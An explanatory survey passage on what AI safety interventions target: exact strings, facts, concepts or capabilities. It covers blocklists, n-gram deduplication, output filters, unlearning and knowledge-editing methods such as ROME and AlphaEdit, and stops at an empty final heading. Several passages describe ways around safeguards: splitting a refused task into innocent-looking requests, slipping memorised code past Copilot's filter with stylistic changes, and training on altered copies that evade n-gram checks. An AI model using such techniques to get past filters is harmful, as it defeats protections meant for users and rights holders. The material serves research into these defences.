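# Strings, facts, concepts and capabilities as targets of AI safety interventions

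## What a safety intervention can target

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers inside it) until it predicts well how a text continues. Training also gives the model facts and skills that nobody chose individually, some of them private or dangerous. A safety intervention is a step developers take to keep such material out of the model or its answers. They may delete documents before training, alter the weights afterwards, train the model to decline certain requests, or check the text that passes between the model and its users.

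Any safety intervention must target a piece of text, a fact, a topic or a skill. The kind of thing it targets is its unit. The choice of unit largely determines what the intervention will catch and what useful ability it will take away.

### Four units

A string is an exact or nearly exact sequence of characters or tokens. "Aspirin thins the blood" and "Aspirin makes blood less likely to clot" are different strings, although a pharmacist would treat them as the same claim.

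That shared claim is a fact, meaning a single statement that can be worded in different ways. Researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, in this case *aspirin, effect, reduced clotting*. The triple doesn't specify what form a question about the fact will take. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, turns each triple into two equivalent questions, one that names the subject and one that shows a picture of it.

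A concept is an entity or topic together with the knowledge attached to it. The concept of blood-thinning drugs, for example, includes aspirin, warfarin and heparin, what each does in the body, which foods interfere with them and when surgeons want patients to stop taking them. Like most concepts, it has vague boundaries, and it is unclear whether it includes vitamin K, which counteracts warfarin. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) points out that a request to forget Stephen King might cover his biography, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations.

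A capability is the ability to carry out a kind of task, such as advising patients on medication. It may draw on many facts and skills at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a 75-year-old woman with high blood pressure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), chronic kidney disease and a history of falls, whose doctor must decide whether to prescribe warfarin. Her irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke, which is a reason to prescribe the drug, but her kidney disease and falls raise the danger of internal bleeding. No single fact settles the decision, and a model that had lost only the aspirin triple would handle her case about as well as before.

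### Where the interventions act

In data filtering, developers remove chosen material, such as pharmacology texts, from the training data before the model learns from it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered the training data of a model with 6.9 billion weights to keep a capability from developing.

Knowledge editing and unlearning both act on the weights of a model that has already learned the material. Editing replaces one fact with another, so an edited model might assert that aspirin promotes clotting. Unlearning makes a model behave as if it had never learned the chosen material. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that editing starts with a predefined target state for the knowledge, whereas unlearning need not replace the old knowledge with anything. For unlearning, developers usually supply a forget set of examples that represent what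 the model should lose and a retain set that represents what it should keep.

Refusal training targets a model's behaviour. Developers train the model to decline requests they judge harmful and to answer the rest. This also changes the model's weights, but the aim is to change what the model does with its knowledge. The model may still encode everything it learned about aspirin but decline to recommend a dose.

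Blocklists and classifiers act on the text going into and out of a model. A blocklist is a list of strings, and a program stops any text that contains one of them. A classifier judges a request, an answer or both, and can block them. It is either a separate model or a small probe that reads the main model's internal activity. Developers often combine several safeguards, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls defence-in-depth, so the safeguards in a single product may target several units.

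An intervention on any of these targets can either remove knowledge from the weights or suppress it, which hides the knowledge but leaves it in the weights. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods by whether their designers intend removal or suppression, and they warn that many methods meant to remove knowledge may in practice only suppress it. Whether an intervention removes or suppresses knowledge is separate from how broad its target is. A developer can suppress a whole concept, or remove one sentence from a dataset and leave the concept untouched.

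### Stated and operational targets

Suppose a company decides that its chatbot must not advise patients on medication. This is the stated target, which is what the developers say they want to block or remove. No training algorithm can use that sentence directly, so someone has to supply data such as a few hundred dosing questions, drug leaflets, or conversations labelled "medical advice" and "other". The operational target is whatever the word list, example set, label or loss function (the score that training reduces) picks out in practice.

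An intervention can cover less than its intended target or more, depending on the examples used. If every dosing question in the set contains a brand name, the model may learn to react to brand names and miss a question about "the small white pill from my cardiologist". If the leaflets are full of general physiology, the intervention may also affect answers to a student revising for a biology exam. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that there is no obvious way to turn an open-ended aim such as forgetting "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" into a concrete task for an algorithm. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, researchers usually reduce a request about an entity, a bias or a capability to a set of samples and hope that the method generalizes from them. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) cites evidence that many methods still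 forget individual instances when the aim is to forget the entity.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) define this gap precisely in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. Let *D* be the training data, *S* the forget set, and *S*-full all examples in *D* that express the unwanted behaviour or concept. In their terms, "untraining" aims for a model that matches one trained on *D* without *S*, while "unlearning" aims for a model that matches one trained on *D* without *S*-full. They give the example of a dataset of shapes where the forget set contains two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three items still recognises circles because many others remain in the data, so only unlearning would remove that ability.

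When *S* is only part of *S*-full, it does not determine what *S*-full is. Twenty sentences about aspirin could be a sample of statements about aspirin, blood thinners, painkillers, or anything printed on a medicine box. The problem is worse for broad capabilities. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that an ability such as detecting edges in images may arise from so many different examples that no natural *S*-full exists, and they leave such cases outside their definition.

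Yoon and colleagues see the same confusion but draw the opposite conclusion about terminology. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified dataset and treat the removal of concepts or dangerous abilities as a matter of policy, since somebody has to choose the boundary. For example, the training data doesn't determine whether a model that must not help with bombs should also lose the relevant general chemistry. They seem right about this, whatever the activity is called, because stating a concept or capability as the target involves a decision about scope that the examples only imply. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) adds that a target should also specify the response wanted afterwards, because specifying only what to remove may leave a model that produces gibberish.

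Researchers can measure how far an intervention spreads beyond its examples. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on facts about invented authors, then used an unlearning method to remove five of the ten facts it had learned about each of 20 authors. After 60 steps, the model's probability for the correct answers had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312 on the facts to be removed. On the other five facts about the same authors it had fallen to 0.624, only slightly below the 0.658 for unrelated authors. So the method damaged the model somewhat overall and made it forget the listed facts in particular, but did not make it forget the authors as a whole.

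A short formula accounts for this. If *g*(F) is the gradient of the loss on the forget set (the direction in which a change of weights most quickly worsens the model's answers there) and *g*(D) the gradient on some other set, then one small unlearning step of size η changes the loss on that other set by approximately

η ⟨*g*(F), *g*(D)⟩,

the step size times the inner product of the two gradients. Forgetting spreads where the gradients point the same way. What the examples have in common is therefore a matter of how the model's answers depend on its weights, and a human reader's idea of the subject may be a poor guide to it. An invented author's birthplace and favourite genre have no connection except the name. Facts about aspirin explain one another, so forgetting might well spread further among them.

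Unlearning can also spread well beyond the intended subject. Triantafillou and colleagues mention a case in which a model that had unlearned the steps for theft also lost the steps for making a bomb, perhaps because harmful answers of all kinds are related inside the model, so that the theft examples stood for something like "harmful instructions". Padding the forget set as a precaution can make the spread worse. When Kim and colleagues added five facts per author that the model had never learned, the figure for unrelated authors dropped to 0.412 instead of 0.658.

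### Observed information, latent information and higher-order concepts

Bogen and colleagues sort targets into three types, which explains why some are much easier to act on than others. Observed information is data that developers explicitly present to the model during training, such as a sentence that gives Susan's phone number. Latent information never appears in the training data, but someone can derive or elicit it from the trained model. If one document mentions that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, then the fact that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday is latent. Higher-order concepts are combinations of the two that show up in the model as coherent abstractions, knowledge or skills. The paper's examples include Spiderman, Marie Curie, justice and mathematical reasoning.

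The four units map onto these classes, though not one to one.

| Unit | Aspirin example | Class in the taxonomy | What developers typically supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | "aspirin thins the blood" | Observed, if the sentence is in the training data | The string itself |
| Fact | aspirin, effect, reduced clotting | Observed, latent or both | A triple, or questions with their answers |
| Concept | blood-thinning drugs | Higher-order concept | Documents or questions about the topic |
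| Capability | advising patients on medication | Higher-order concept | Documents from the field, test questions, labelled requests |

Facts are hard to classify because the same fact can be both observed and latent information. The effect of aspirin on clotting is observed because many documents state it, and latent because it follows from what aspirin does to platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot. Deleting every sentence that states the fact would not stop a model from inferring it. Concepts and capabilities share a class, and Bogen and colleagues admit that even the line between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary. The distinction between knowing about blood thinners and being able to advise a patient therefore has to come from elsewhere. It matters in practice because someone can know the pharmacology and still give bad advice.

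The taxonomy shows a limit on removal. A developer can find observed information in a dataset and delete it before training, but latent information and higher-order concepts aren't contained in any single record that could be deleted. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this with CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw Mickey Mouse, because the pictures included people's own holiday photographs from Disney parks. A deletion broad enough to prevent every such recovery would also remove a great deal of other material. To be sure of removing Spiderman, a developer might have to discard comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. The same problem arises in safety, because high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and hardly anyone wants a model without it.

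### Four tests of the unit

Developers rarely know an intervention's full operational target, so researchers work it out from the model's behaviour. They change a request in a controlled way and check whether the intervention still works. Four such changes are especially informative.

*Rewording* changes the words but keeps the language and the meaning. A tester might use aspirin's chemical name and ask whether acetylsalicylic acid slows clotting. An intervention that stops only the original sentence targets a string, whatever its developers call the target, while one that also stops the paraphrases targets something closer to the fact.

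*Translation* replaces nearly every token but preserves the fact, the concept and the task. Any intervention on English strings will miss a question in Swahili. For interventions on facts, concepts or capabilities, translation tests whether the language of the examples has become part of the operational target. Developers rarely intend that, but it can happen when all their examples are in English, because the examples then share a language as well as the intended target.

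*Inference from remaining facts* tests the model without mentioning the target. The tester asks what follows from facts the intervention left in the model: aspirin keeps platelets from sticking together, and platelets that stick together start clots, so what does aspirin do to clotting? Researchers call a question that requires combining two or more facts a multi-hop question. A correct answer indicates that the intervention removed one statement but left the surrounding concept intact. Whether that is a failure depends on the stated target. Yoon and colleagues ask whether removing the fact that Paris is the capital of France should also stop a model from stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. That inference may be acceptable to someone who wanted to remove only the original statement, but a developer who wanted to keep a dangerous conclusion out of reach would consider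 such an inference a serious failure.

*Splitting a task* divides it into requests that each look harmless, after which the user combines the answers. Papers call this a decomposition attack. If the chatbot will not advise a user about the 75-year-old woman, the user could ask three textbook questions in separate conversations, about what warfarin does, how kidney disease affects bleeding, and how doctors weigh the risk of falls. The test shows whether the intervention works on single exchanges or on the task as a whole. A filter that judges one message at a time targets single messages, even if it is labelled "medical advice". To withstand the test, a system must either lack the pieces, which means lacking ordinary pharmacology, or be able to connect requests that arrive separately.

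## Targeting strings: blocklists and text matching

The simplest safety interventions compare one text with another. A program can check text against a blocklist or an index of protected documents, then delete matching training data or block matching answers. It needs no training examples and applies the same rule to every text. When it blocks something, an auditor can look up the entry that matched, which nobody can do when the intervention is a change to billions of weights.

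### Harms that lie in the wording

For some harms, the string is also the right target. A password is dangerous only as an exact sequence of characters, so a model that reveals just that someone's password mentions a dog does little harm. Copyright is partly similar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* that US law generally leaves the facts in a protected work free for anyone to use, while a long verbatim quotation risks a lawsuit. They consider it overkill to make a model forget a newspaper article entirely, because the model would also lose facts that it may lawfully repeat.

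Interventions that target more than wording can damage a model's ability to answer factual questions. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refuse to reproduce five novels but still answer factual questions about them. Verbatim copying fell to almost nothing, but 58% of the factual answers degenerated into repetitive loops, compared with 10–14% on a second model. A filter that only checks wording leaves factual answers alone. It also rarely blocks a long passage by accident, since unrelated books in the same study shared no run of ten or more words.

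Regulators have also moved towards targeting outputs. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that defends the public domain, reports that the final EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI dropped a measure against memorisation. Signatories instead commit to safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way, so suppressing those outputs is enough to comply. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a US case that authors brought against the AI company Anthropic, the court noted that the company used software to keep infringing material from users (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025).

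The code-hosting company GitHub runs a string filter in Copilot, its coding assistant. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring spaces. According to GitHub's documentation, the filter compares a suggestion and the code around it with an index of all public repositories on GitHub, then discards a match or shows it with a link to the source. Matches typically occur in less than one percent of suggestions. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so the filter can miss recent code.

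Text matching works less well for personal records than for passwords, because personal records include facts, such as a person's birthplace, that can be stated in any number of sentences, as well as strings such as e-mail addresses.

### Word lists and n-grams

The crudest form of text matching checks for words on a list. If the list contains "warfarin", it blocks both a question about poisoning someone and a patient's question about eating spinach while taking the drug, and it misses any brand name not on the list. Longer matches are more selective, so many systems compare n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, characters or tokens.

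Take the sentence "aspirin thins the blood and prevents strokes". It has seven words and therefore five runs of three, from "aspirin thins the" to "and prevents strokes". If an editor replaces "prevents" with "reduces", three of the runs survive and two change. The two versions then have seven distinct runs between them, of which they share three. The ratio of shared runs to all distinct runs, here 3/7 or 0.43, is their Jaccard similarity. It depends heavily on *n*:

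| *n* | Runs in each sentence | Shared runs | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A small *n* catches edited copies but also unrelated text. At *n* = 2, "cold weather thins the crowd" matches the original because both contain "thins the". A large *n* avoids such false matches but misses copies with a few scattered edits. No choice of *n* catches "acetylsalicylic acid slows clotting", which shares no words with the original.

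Developers can set a similarity threshold, or they can count a single shared run of text as a match. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) uses the second rule to define n-gram membership. A text *x* is a member of a dataset *D* if at least one document in *D* shares an n-gram with *x*. When *n* equals the length of *x*, only an exact copy counts. Developers use similar rules to check whether test questions have leaked into training data. The paper's examples are GPT-4, where the check used overlaps of 50 characters, and Llama 3, where it used runs of eight tokens.

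### Removing duplicates and filtering outputs

Developers match training documents against each other mainly to remove duplicates, because models tend to memorise text that occurs many times. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that duplicate counts account for most memorisation in datasets with many repeats. According to *Merlin* (2026), Lee and colleagues showed in 2022 that deleting exactly repeated passages cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold.

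Exact matching misses many near-duplicates. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that exact matching identified 5.8% of 13,197 real prompts from chatbot users as duplicates, while a near-duplicate method identified 31.3%. *FOLD* (2026) describes near-duplicate removal as the dominant technique for cleaning text collections.

Comparing every pair of documents on the web would take far too long, so near-duplicate methods compare short numerical fingerprints. The developers of *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), a training set of mathematical text, computed 20 groups of 13 numbers from each document's 24-character runs. Two documents count as likely duplicates if all 13 numbers agree in at least one group. For documents with Jaccard similarity *S*, the probability of this is

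*P* = 1 − (1 − *S*¹³)²⁰,

which comes to about 3% at *S* = 0.6, 68% at 0.8 and 99.7% at 0.9. The method therefore has a fairly sharp threshold, although some close copies slip through.

Better models may make any such threshold less useful. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, documents with the same meaning produce the same gradients, so a paraphrase affects training much as a copy would. A string filter would then catch less and less of the repetition that affects training.

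Deduplication reduces memorisation but doesn't rule it out, so developers also check what a model writes. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter called MemFree, which checks each token before the model adds it. If the token would complete an n-gram from the training data, MemFree sets its probability to zero and the model picks another. MemFree stores the n-grams in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored entry but occasionally reports one that isn't there. The table for all ten-token n-grams in an 800-gigabyte training set took up 40.5 gigabytes, or 1.6 gigabytes without those that occurred only once.

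With every run stored, this filter guarantees that no ten-token copy gets out. Its stated target was private or protected content, though, and a model can still reproduce the substance of a passage without copying ten tokens in a row. When MemFree blocked the exact continuation, models produced the same text with spelling errors, different punctuation or synonyms. Ippolito and colleagues also got memorised code past Copilot's filter by making ordinary changes of style in the prompt. In a separate count without any filter, measured memorisation was up to twice as high when near-verbatim continuations were included along with exact ones.

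### Retraining without the matching text

Liu and colleagues tested whether deleting text before training prevents a model from copying it. They trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. Their main model, with 1.6 billion weights, did so for 151,598 sequences.

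The researchers then slid a 50-token window across the training data and deleted every window that shared an n-gram with any of these sequences. They did this for four values of *n*, each time training a new model from scratch on the remaining text and repeating the test.

| Filter | Training tokens kept | Sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| *n* = 50 (exact copies only) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
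| *n* = 20 | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| *n* = 10 | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| *n* = 5 | 69% | 1.1% |

Exact filtering failed for two in five sequences, and for between 40% and 48% in models of other sizes. These percentages cover only text that the original model had memorised, which tends to be text that appears many times on the web. They don't mean that a model can reproduce 40% of whatever a developer deletes.

To find out why sequences survived exact filtering, Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text similar to a few of them and found near-duplicates every time. A passage from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution survived because other pages quote it with a comma missing or a phrase cut. Website templates also produce near-duplicates, since a page about one family's coat of arms may differ from the next only in the surname. Other sequences survived because shorter stretches of them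 remained in the data.

Stricter filters remove most of these copies, and the sequences that remain are increasingly predictable patterns, such as the alphabet or the ten times table, which a model can continue without having seen that particular sequence. None of the remaining sequences found in models of up to 2.8 billion weights required more creative generalisation.

These results are more favorable to string filters than the 40% figure alone suggests. Filtering with *n* = 10 removes 1.6% of the data and prevents all but 2.6% of the completions. Lowering *n* to 5 removes almost another 30% of the data, mostly to suppress harmless patterns. Researchers commonly treat retraining without the listed documents as the gold standard for unlearning, but here the retrained model could still produce many of the deleted sequences, so such retraining does not prove forgetting.

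An adversary can also exploit the rule. Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a *New York Times* article, and fine-tuned existing models on up to 2,000 altered copies of each. No copy shared an n-gram with the original. Some contained only fragments, some had random tokens in place of real ones, and some had irregular capitals, which change the tokens but not the words. The copies lack different parts of the text, so a model can learn the whole text from all of them together.

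The fragments mostly failed. Random replacements worked even on a model with half a billion weights, and irregular capitals usually worked too. Some models needed only a few training steps, and larger ones usually did better. Liu and colleagues conclude that changing *n* or the measure of similarity won't solve the problem, because making the altered copies requires the full text, and n-gram membership ignores that hidden source of information. They did not get the same effect with naturally occurring text. The weakness therefore matters most where someone plants material in the training data, or where a dishonest developer wants to train on test questions without detection.

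### Learning from paraphrases

Paraphrases occur even without an adversary, and a model may or may not learn the same thing from them as from identical copies. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on a large web collection after inserting chosen texts into it a known number of times. For two of the models, with one billion and eight billion weights, they paraphrased the inserted questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and short biographies of invented people. A model received, for example, 64 different versions of a biography instead of 64 identical copies.

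Both models scored at chance on the original MMLU questions, even though they had trained on paraphrases of them with the answers. But these models are weak by current standards. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text without any insertions scored 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A more capable model might well connect the paraphrases with the originals.

Personal details did carry over from paraphrased training text. In one test, the researchers supplied a biography with one detail missing and a list of candidates to fill it. The larger model picked the right one 89% of the time after training on paraphrases, compared with 100% after training on exact copies. But when they supplied only the person's name, the details were easier to recover from the model trained on paraphrases. Wei and colleagues think that varied wording produces a stronger memory of the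 meaning, while exact repetition produces a memory of the sentence. The effect depended on model size, and they could not get the smaller model to write out the details.

String matching can still partly work against these paraphrases because each one had to contain every biographical detail in a form that a string-matching program could find. A filter for the person's e-mail address would therefore have caught all the paraphrases, though a filter for the original sentences would have missed them. Developers who want to protect a record would do better to list its identifiers than the sentences around them. This won't work for a birthplace such as Phoenix, which many harmless documents mention.

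### String matching as a first stage

String matching doesn't have to be used alone. Because a string check takes little compute, a system can run it on everything and reserve a slower check for the matches, as the *Deep Ignorance* pipeline does with its keyword stage. The list can then be broader. A broad list wastes a lot of good data if every match deletes a document, but if a match only sends the document to a classifier, a false alarm just adds one more check.

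Zhang and colleagues built a system of this kind, BloomScrub, for models they fine-tuned on news articles. A Bloom filter finds verbatim quotations in an answer, a language model rewrites them, and the filter checks the result. If long quotations remain after several rounds, the system can decline to answer. BloomScrub reduced the share of answers containing a quotation of more than 100 characters from around 20% to 0.1% or less, and the models answered factual questions about the articles almost as well as before.

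The rewriting model can make exceptions that a plain filter can't, such as leaving in place "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", a 62-character name that MemFree would break up. A developer who wants a hard limit can use the final string check, which enforces the limit however badly the model rewrites but causes some refusals. The rewriting model acts only on what the filter finds, so a close paraphrase of an article passes through unchanged because it contains no long quotation. Zhang and colleagues leave such non-literal copying as an open problem.

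## Targeting facts: knowledge editing and the deletion of single facts

Many complaints about a language model concern a single claim, however the model words it. The model may tell strangers where someone was born, or it may give an answer that is out of date. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that still names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, although Jakub Pachocki has taken over. A text filter could block the old name but couldn't supply the new one, and retraining a large model to change one name would be very expensive.

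Deletion requests can be just as narrow. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) imagine a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and doesn't want a model to answer questions about them. They expect most requests to erase personal data under the "right to be forgotten" to involve rare documents like this one. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) mention the biography of a public figure, from which the private details should be removed without losing the professional record. Targeting anything broader than the private facts would delete that record too.

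Facts are also easy to specify and check, since most have one right answer, and changing a single fact should leave the rest of the model alone. Early results supported this expectation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one matrix in one layer. ROME was used to insert 7,500 false statements, one at a time, into GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The edited model preferred the false answer for practically all of the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrased ones. Its score on similar subjects, which the edits should not have affected, fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%.

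### How an edit works

ROME starts from a triple such as *Space Needle, location, Seattle*. To find where the model recalls such facts, Meng and colleagues ran it three times on each of 1,000 statements. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the normal run. Restoring a middle-layer state at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. Most of the effect came from the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

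They therefore treat a matrix *W* in this block as a store. It takes an input vector *k*, the key, and returns an output vector *v* = *Wk*, the value. The key encodes the subject and the value encodes what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It runs the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", records the vector entering *W* at the last token, and averages the results to get the key *k*₁.
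2. It searches for a value *v*₁ that makes "Paris" as likely as possible after a prompt such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing.
3. It changes *W* so that *k*₁ leads to *v*₁, with as little effect as possible on everything else in the store.

The third step is a constrained least-squares problem. Let the columns of *K*₀ be keys that the model already uses and those of *V*₀ their values. ROME looks for a new matrix *W*′ that minimises ‖*W*′*K*₀ − *V*₀‖² subject to *W*′*k*₁ = *v*₁. The solution is

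*W*′ = *W* + (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁)(*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ / (*k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₁),

where ᵀ turns a column into a row and *C* is the average of *kk*ᵀ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. The difference *v*₁ − *Wk*₁ is the correction that the edited subject needs. Any other key *k* receives the same correction multiplied by

*k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k* / *k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₁,

which is 1 for the edited subject and 0 for a key that has nothing in common with it by this measure. A subject with a factor of 0.3 gets 30% of the push towards Paris. An edit therefore spreads to subjects with similar keys, whether or not a person would consider them related.

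ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, MEMIT drops the requirement that the new value be exact and minimises the total squared error on old and new facts together. If *K*₁ and *V*₁ hold the keys and values of all the new facts, and *R* = *V*₁ − *WK*₁ is the error that the old matrix makes on them, then MEMIT adds

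Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*λC* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

to *W*. The number *λ*, typically 15,000, sets how much weight the old facts get. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six of them in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. After 10,000 simultaneous edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the same edits one by one.

Repeated edits still cause trouble. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that both methods did more and more damage to neighbouring facts as edits accumulated. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this by restricting the directions in which *W* can change. They collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts in *K*₀ and find the directions that these keys hardly use, which are the eigenvectors of *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ with eigenvalues close to zero. With those eigenvectors as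 the columns of a matrix *U*, the projection *P* = *UU*ᵀ keeps only the part of a change that lies in the unused directions. Since *PK*₀ is then practically zero,

(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀,

and the sampled facts keep their values however large the edit is. The full update is

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ*P*(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹,

where *K*ₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method also protects, and *I* is the identity matrix, which keeps the change small.

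The guarantee covers only the sampled keys. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 (eight billion weights), AlphaEdit's success rate was 98.9%, far above MEMIT's 65.7%. But the score for similar subjects, which the edits should not have affected, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

### Where the scores draw the boundary of a fact

*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines an ideal edit by its scope, the set of inputs whose answers should change. An ideally edited model gives the new answer for inputs in the scope and behaves exactly as before on all others. Researchers can't list every input in the scope, so they test a few kinds of question, each of which implies a different view of which inputs belong in it.

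| Score | Example after moving the Space Needle to Paris | Correct answer | Implied boundary of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success (efficacy, reliability) | "The Space Needle is located in the city of" | Paris | The prompt used for the edit |
| Paraphrase (generalization) | "Where can tourists visit the Space Needle?" | Paris | All wordings of the same statement |
| Locality (specificity) | "Which city is Pike Place Market in?" | Seattle | Other facts are outside |
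| Portability | "Which country is the Space Needle in?" | France | Consequences are inside |

Studies define a successful edit in two ways. On CounterFact, a widely used set of false statements, an edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The model doesn't have to produce the new answer, and a model that had lost all relevant knowledge would score around 50%. Yao and colleagues use a stricter test that requires the new answer to be the model's first choice.

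Locality depends even more on the choice of questions. Some tests use questions about randomly chosen facts, but Meng and colleagues found these tests too insensitive to detect much damage. CounterFact uses questions about other subjects that share the old answer, such as other places in Seattle when the edit moves a place out of Seattle. Huang and colleagues ask about the same subject instead, for example who OpenAI's chief executive is after an edit changes its chief scientist.

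Locality and portability can also conflict. The Space Needle's country follows from its city, so an edit to the city should carry over to the country. But the country is also a separate fact about the same subject, so under locality it might seem that the edit should leave it unchanged. As with a concept, someone has to choose which facts fall inside the boundary.

### One subject phrase in one kind of prompt

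The stated target of an edit is a fact, but ROME computes the key from one name for the subject and fits the value to one prompt about it. In practice, the target is therefore often a particular phrase followed by a particular kind of question.

Most standard paraphrase tests reword the relation but keep the subject's name, so they can miss edits that fail when the name changes. When Yao and colleagues replaced the name with an alias or synonym, ROME's accuracy on GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion weights, was 44.6%, compared with 95.5% on ordinary paraphrases. MEMIT's was 31.0%, compared with 71.4%. Edits also depend on the direction in which a fact is stated. According to Meng and colleagues, "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

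The target is also too broad in one respect. The key represents the subject without the relation, so the new value appears whenever the name does, including in questions about the tower's height or architect. ROME relies on its penalty term to limit the damage. For example, after an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, a claim that was not part of the edit. The physicist Robert Millikan's field remained unchanged.

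### How well editing works now

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores after 2,000 edits on all three original models. AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5-3B, where it had 99.8% success and locality fell by only four points, but it failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. They suspect it fails on Gemma-2 because that model rescales the feed-forward block's output, so a change to *W* no longer has the effect the formula predicts.

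At 5,000 edits, success fell to between 48% and 49% on all four models Suresh and Hariharan tested at that scale, which is about what guessing would give. GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits, but they don't know whether this recovery is real. They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when their success scores were high. Bugs in the published software may be partly responsible.

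The most important result for safety is that Llama 3's score on XSTest dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. XSTest measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound unsafe. None of the edits concerned refusals, so a long series of factual corrections can damage a safeguard it doesn't target.

Newer methods are designed to make the edit itself more precise. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) argues that AlphaEdit constrains how *W* changes but not the key and value that determine that change. For instance, the key for the browser Chrome also carries features that many subjects share, such as being a proper noun. SUIT removes those shared features from the key and limits the change in value to two directions, one for the old answer and one for the new. It preserved other facts much better than AlphaEdit without reducing editing success.

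Huang and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the evidence, because older datasets include many questions that models answer correctly before any edit. They built a test entirely from errors that each model had made. One fine-tuning method that had scored nearly 100% on three older datasets fixed only around 60% of these errors in two of the three models. MEMIT's results fell similarly. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights, and it was the only approach that clearly helped with differently phrased questions. It was less reliable when a user insisted that the answer was wrong.

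Editing can reliably install a few thousand new answers in some models, but a high success score is weak evidence that a model can use the corrected fact. The models in these tests are also small by current standards.

### Deleting a fact without replacing it

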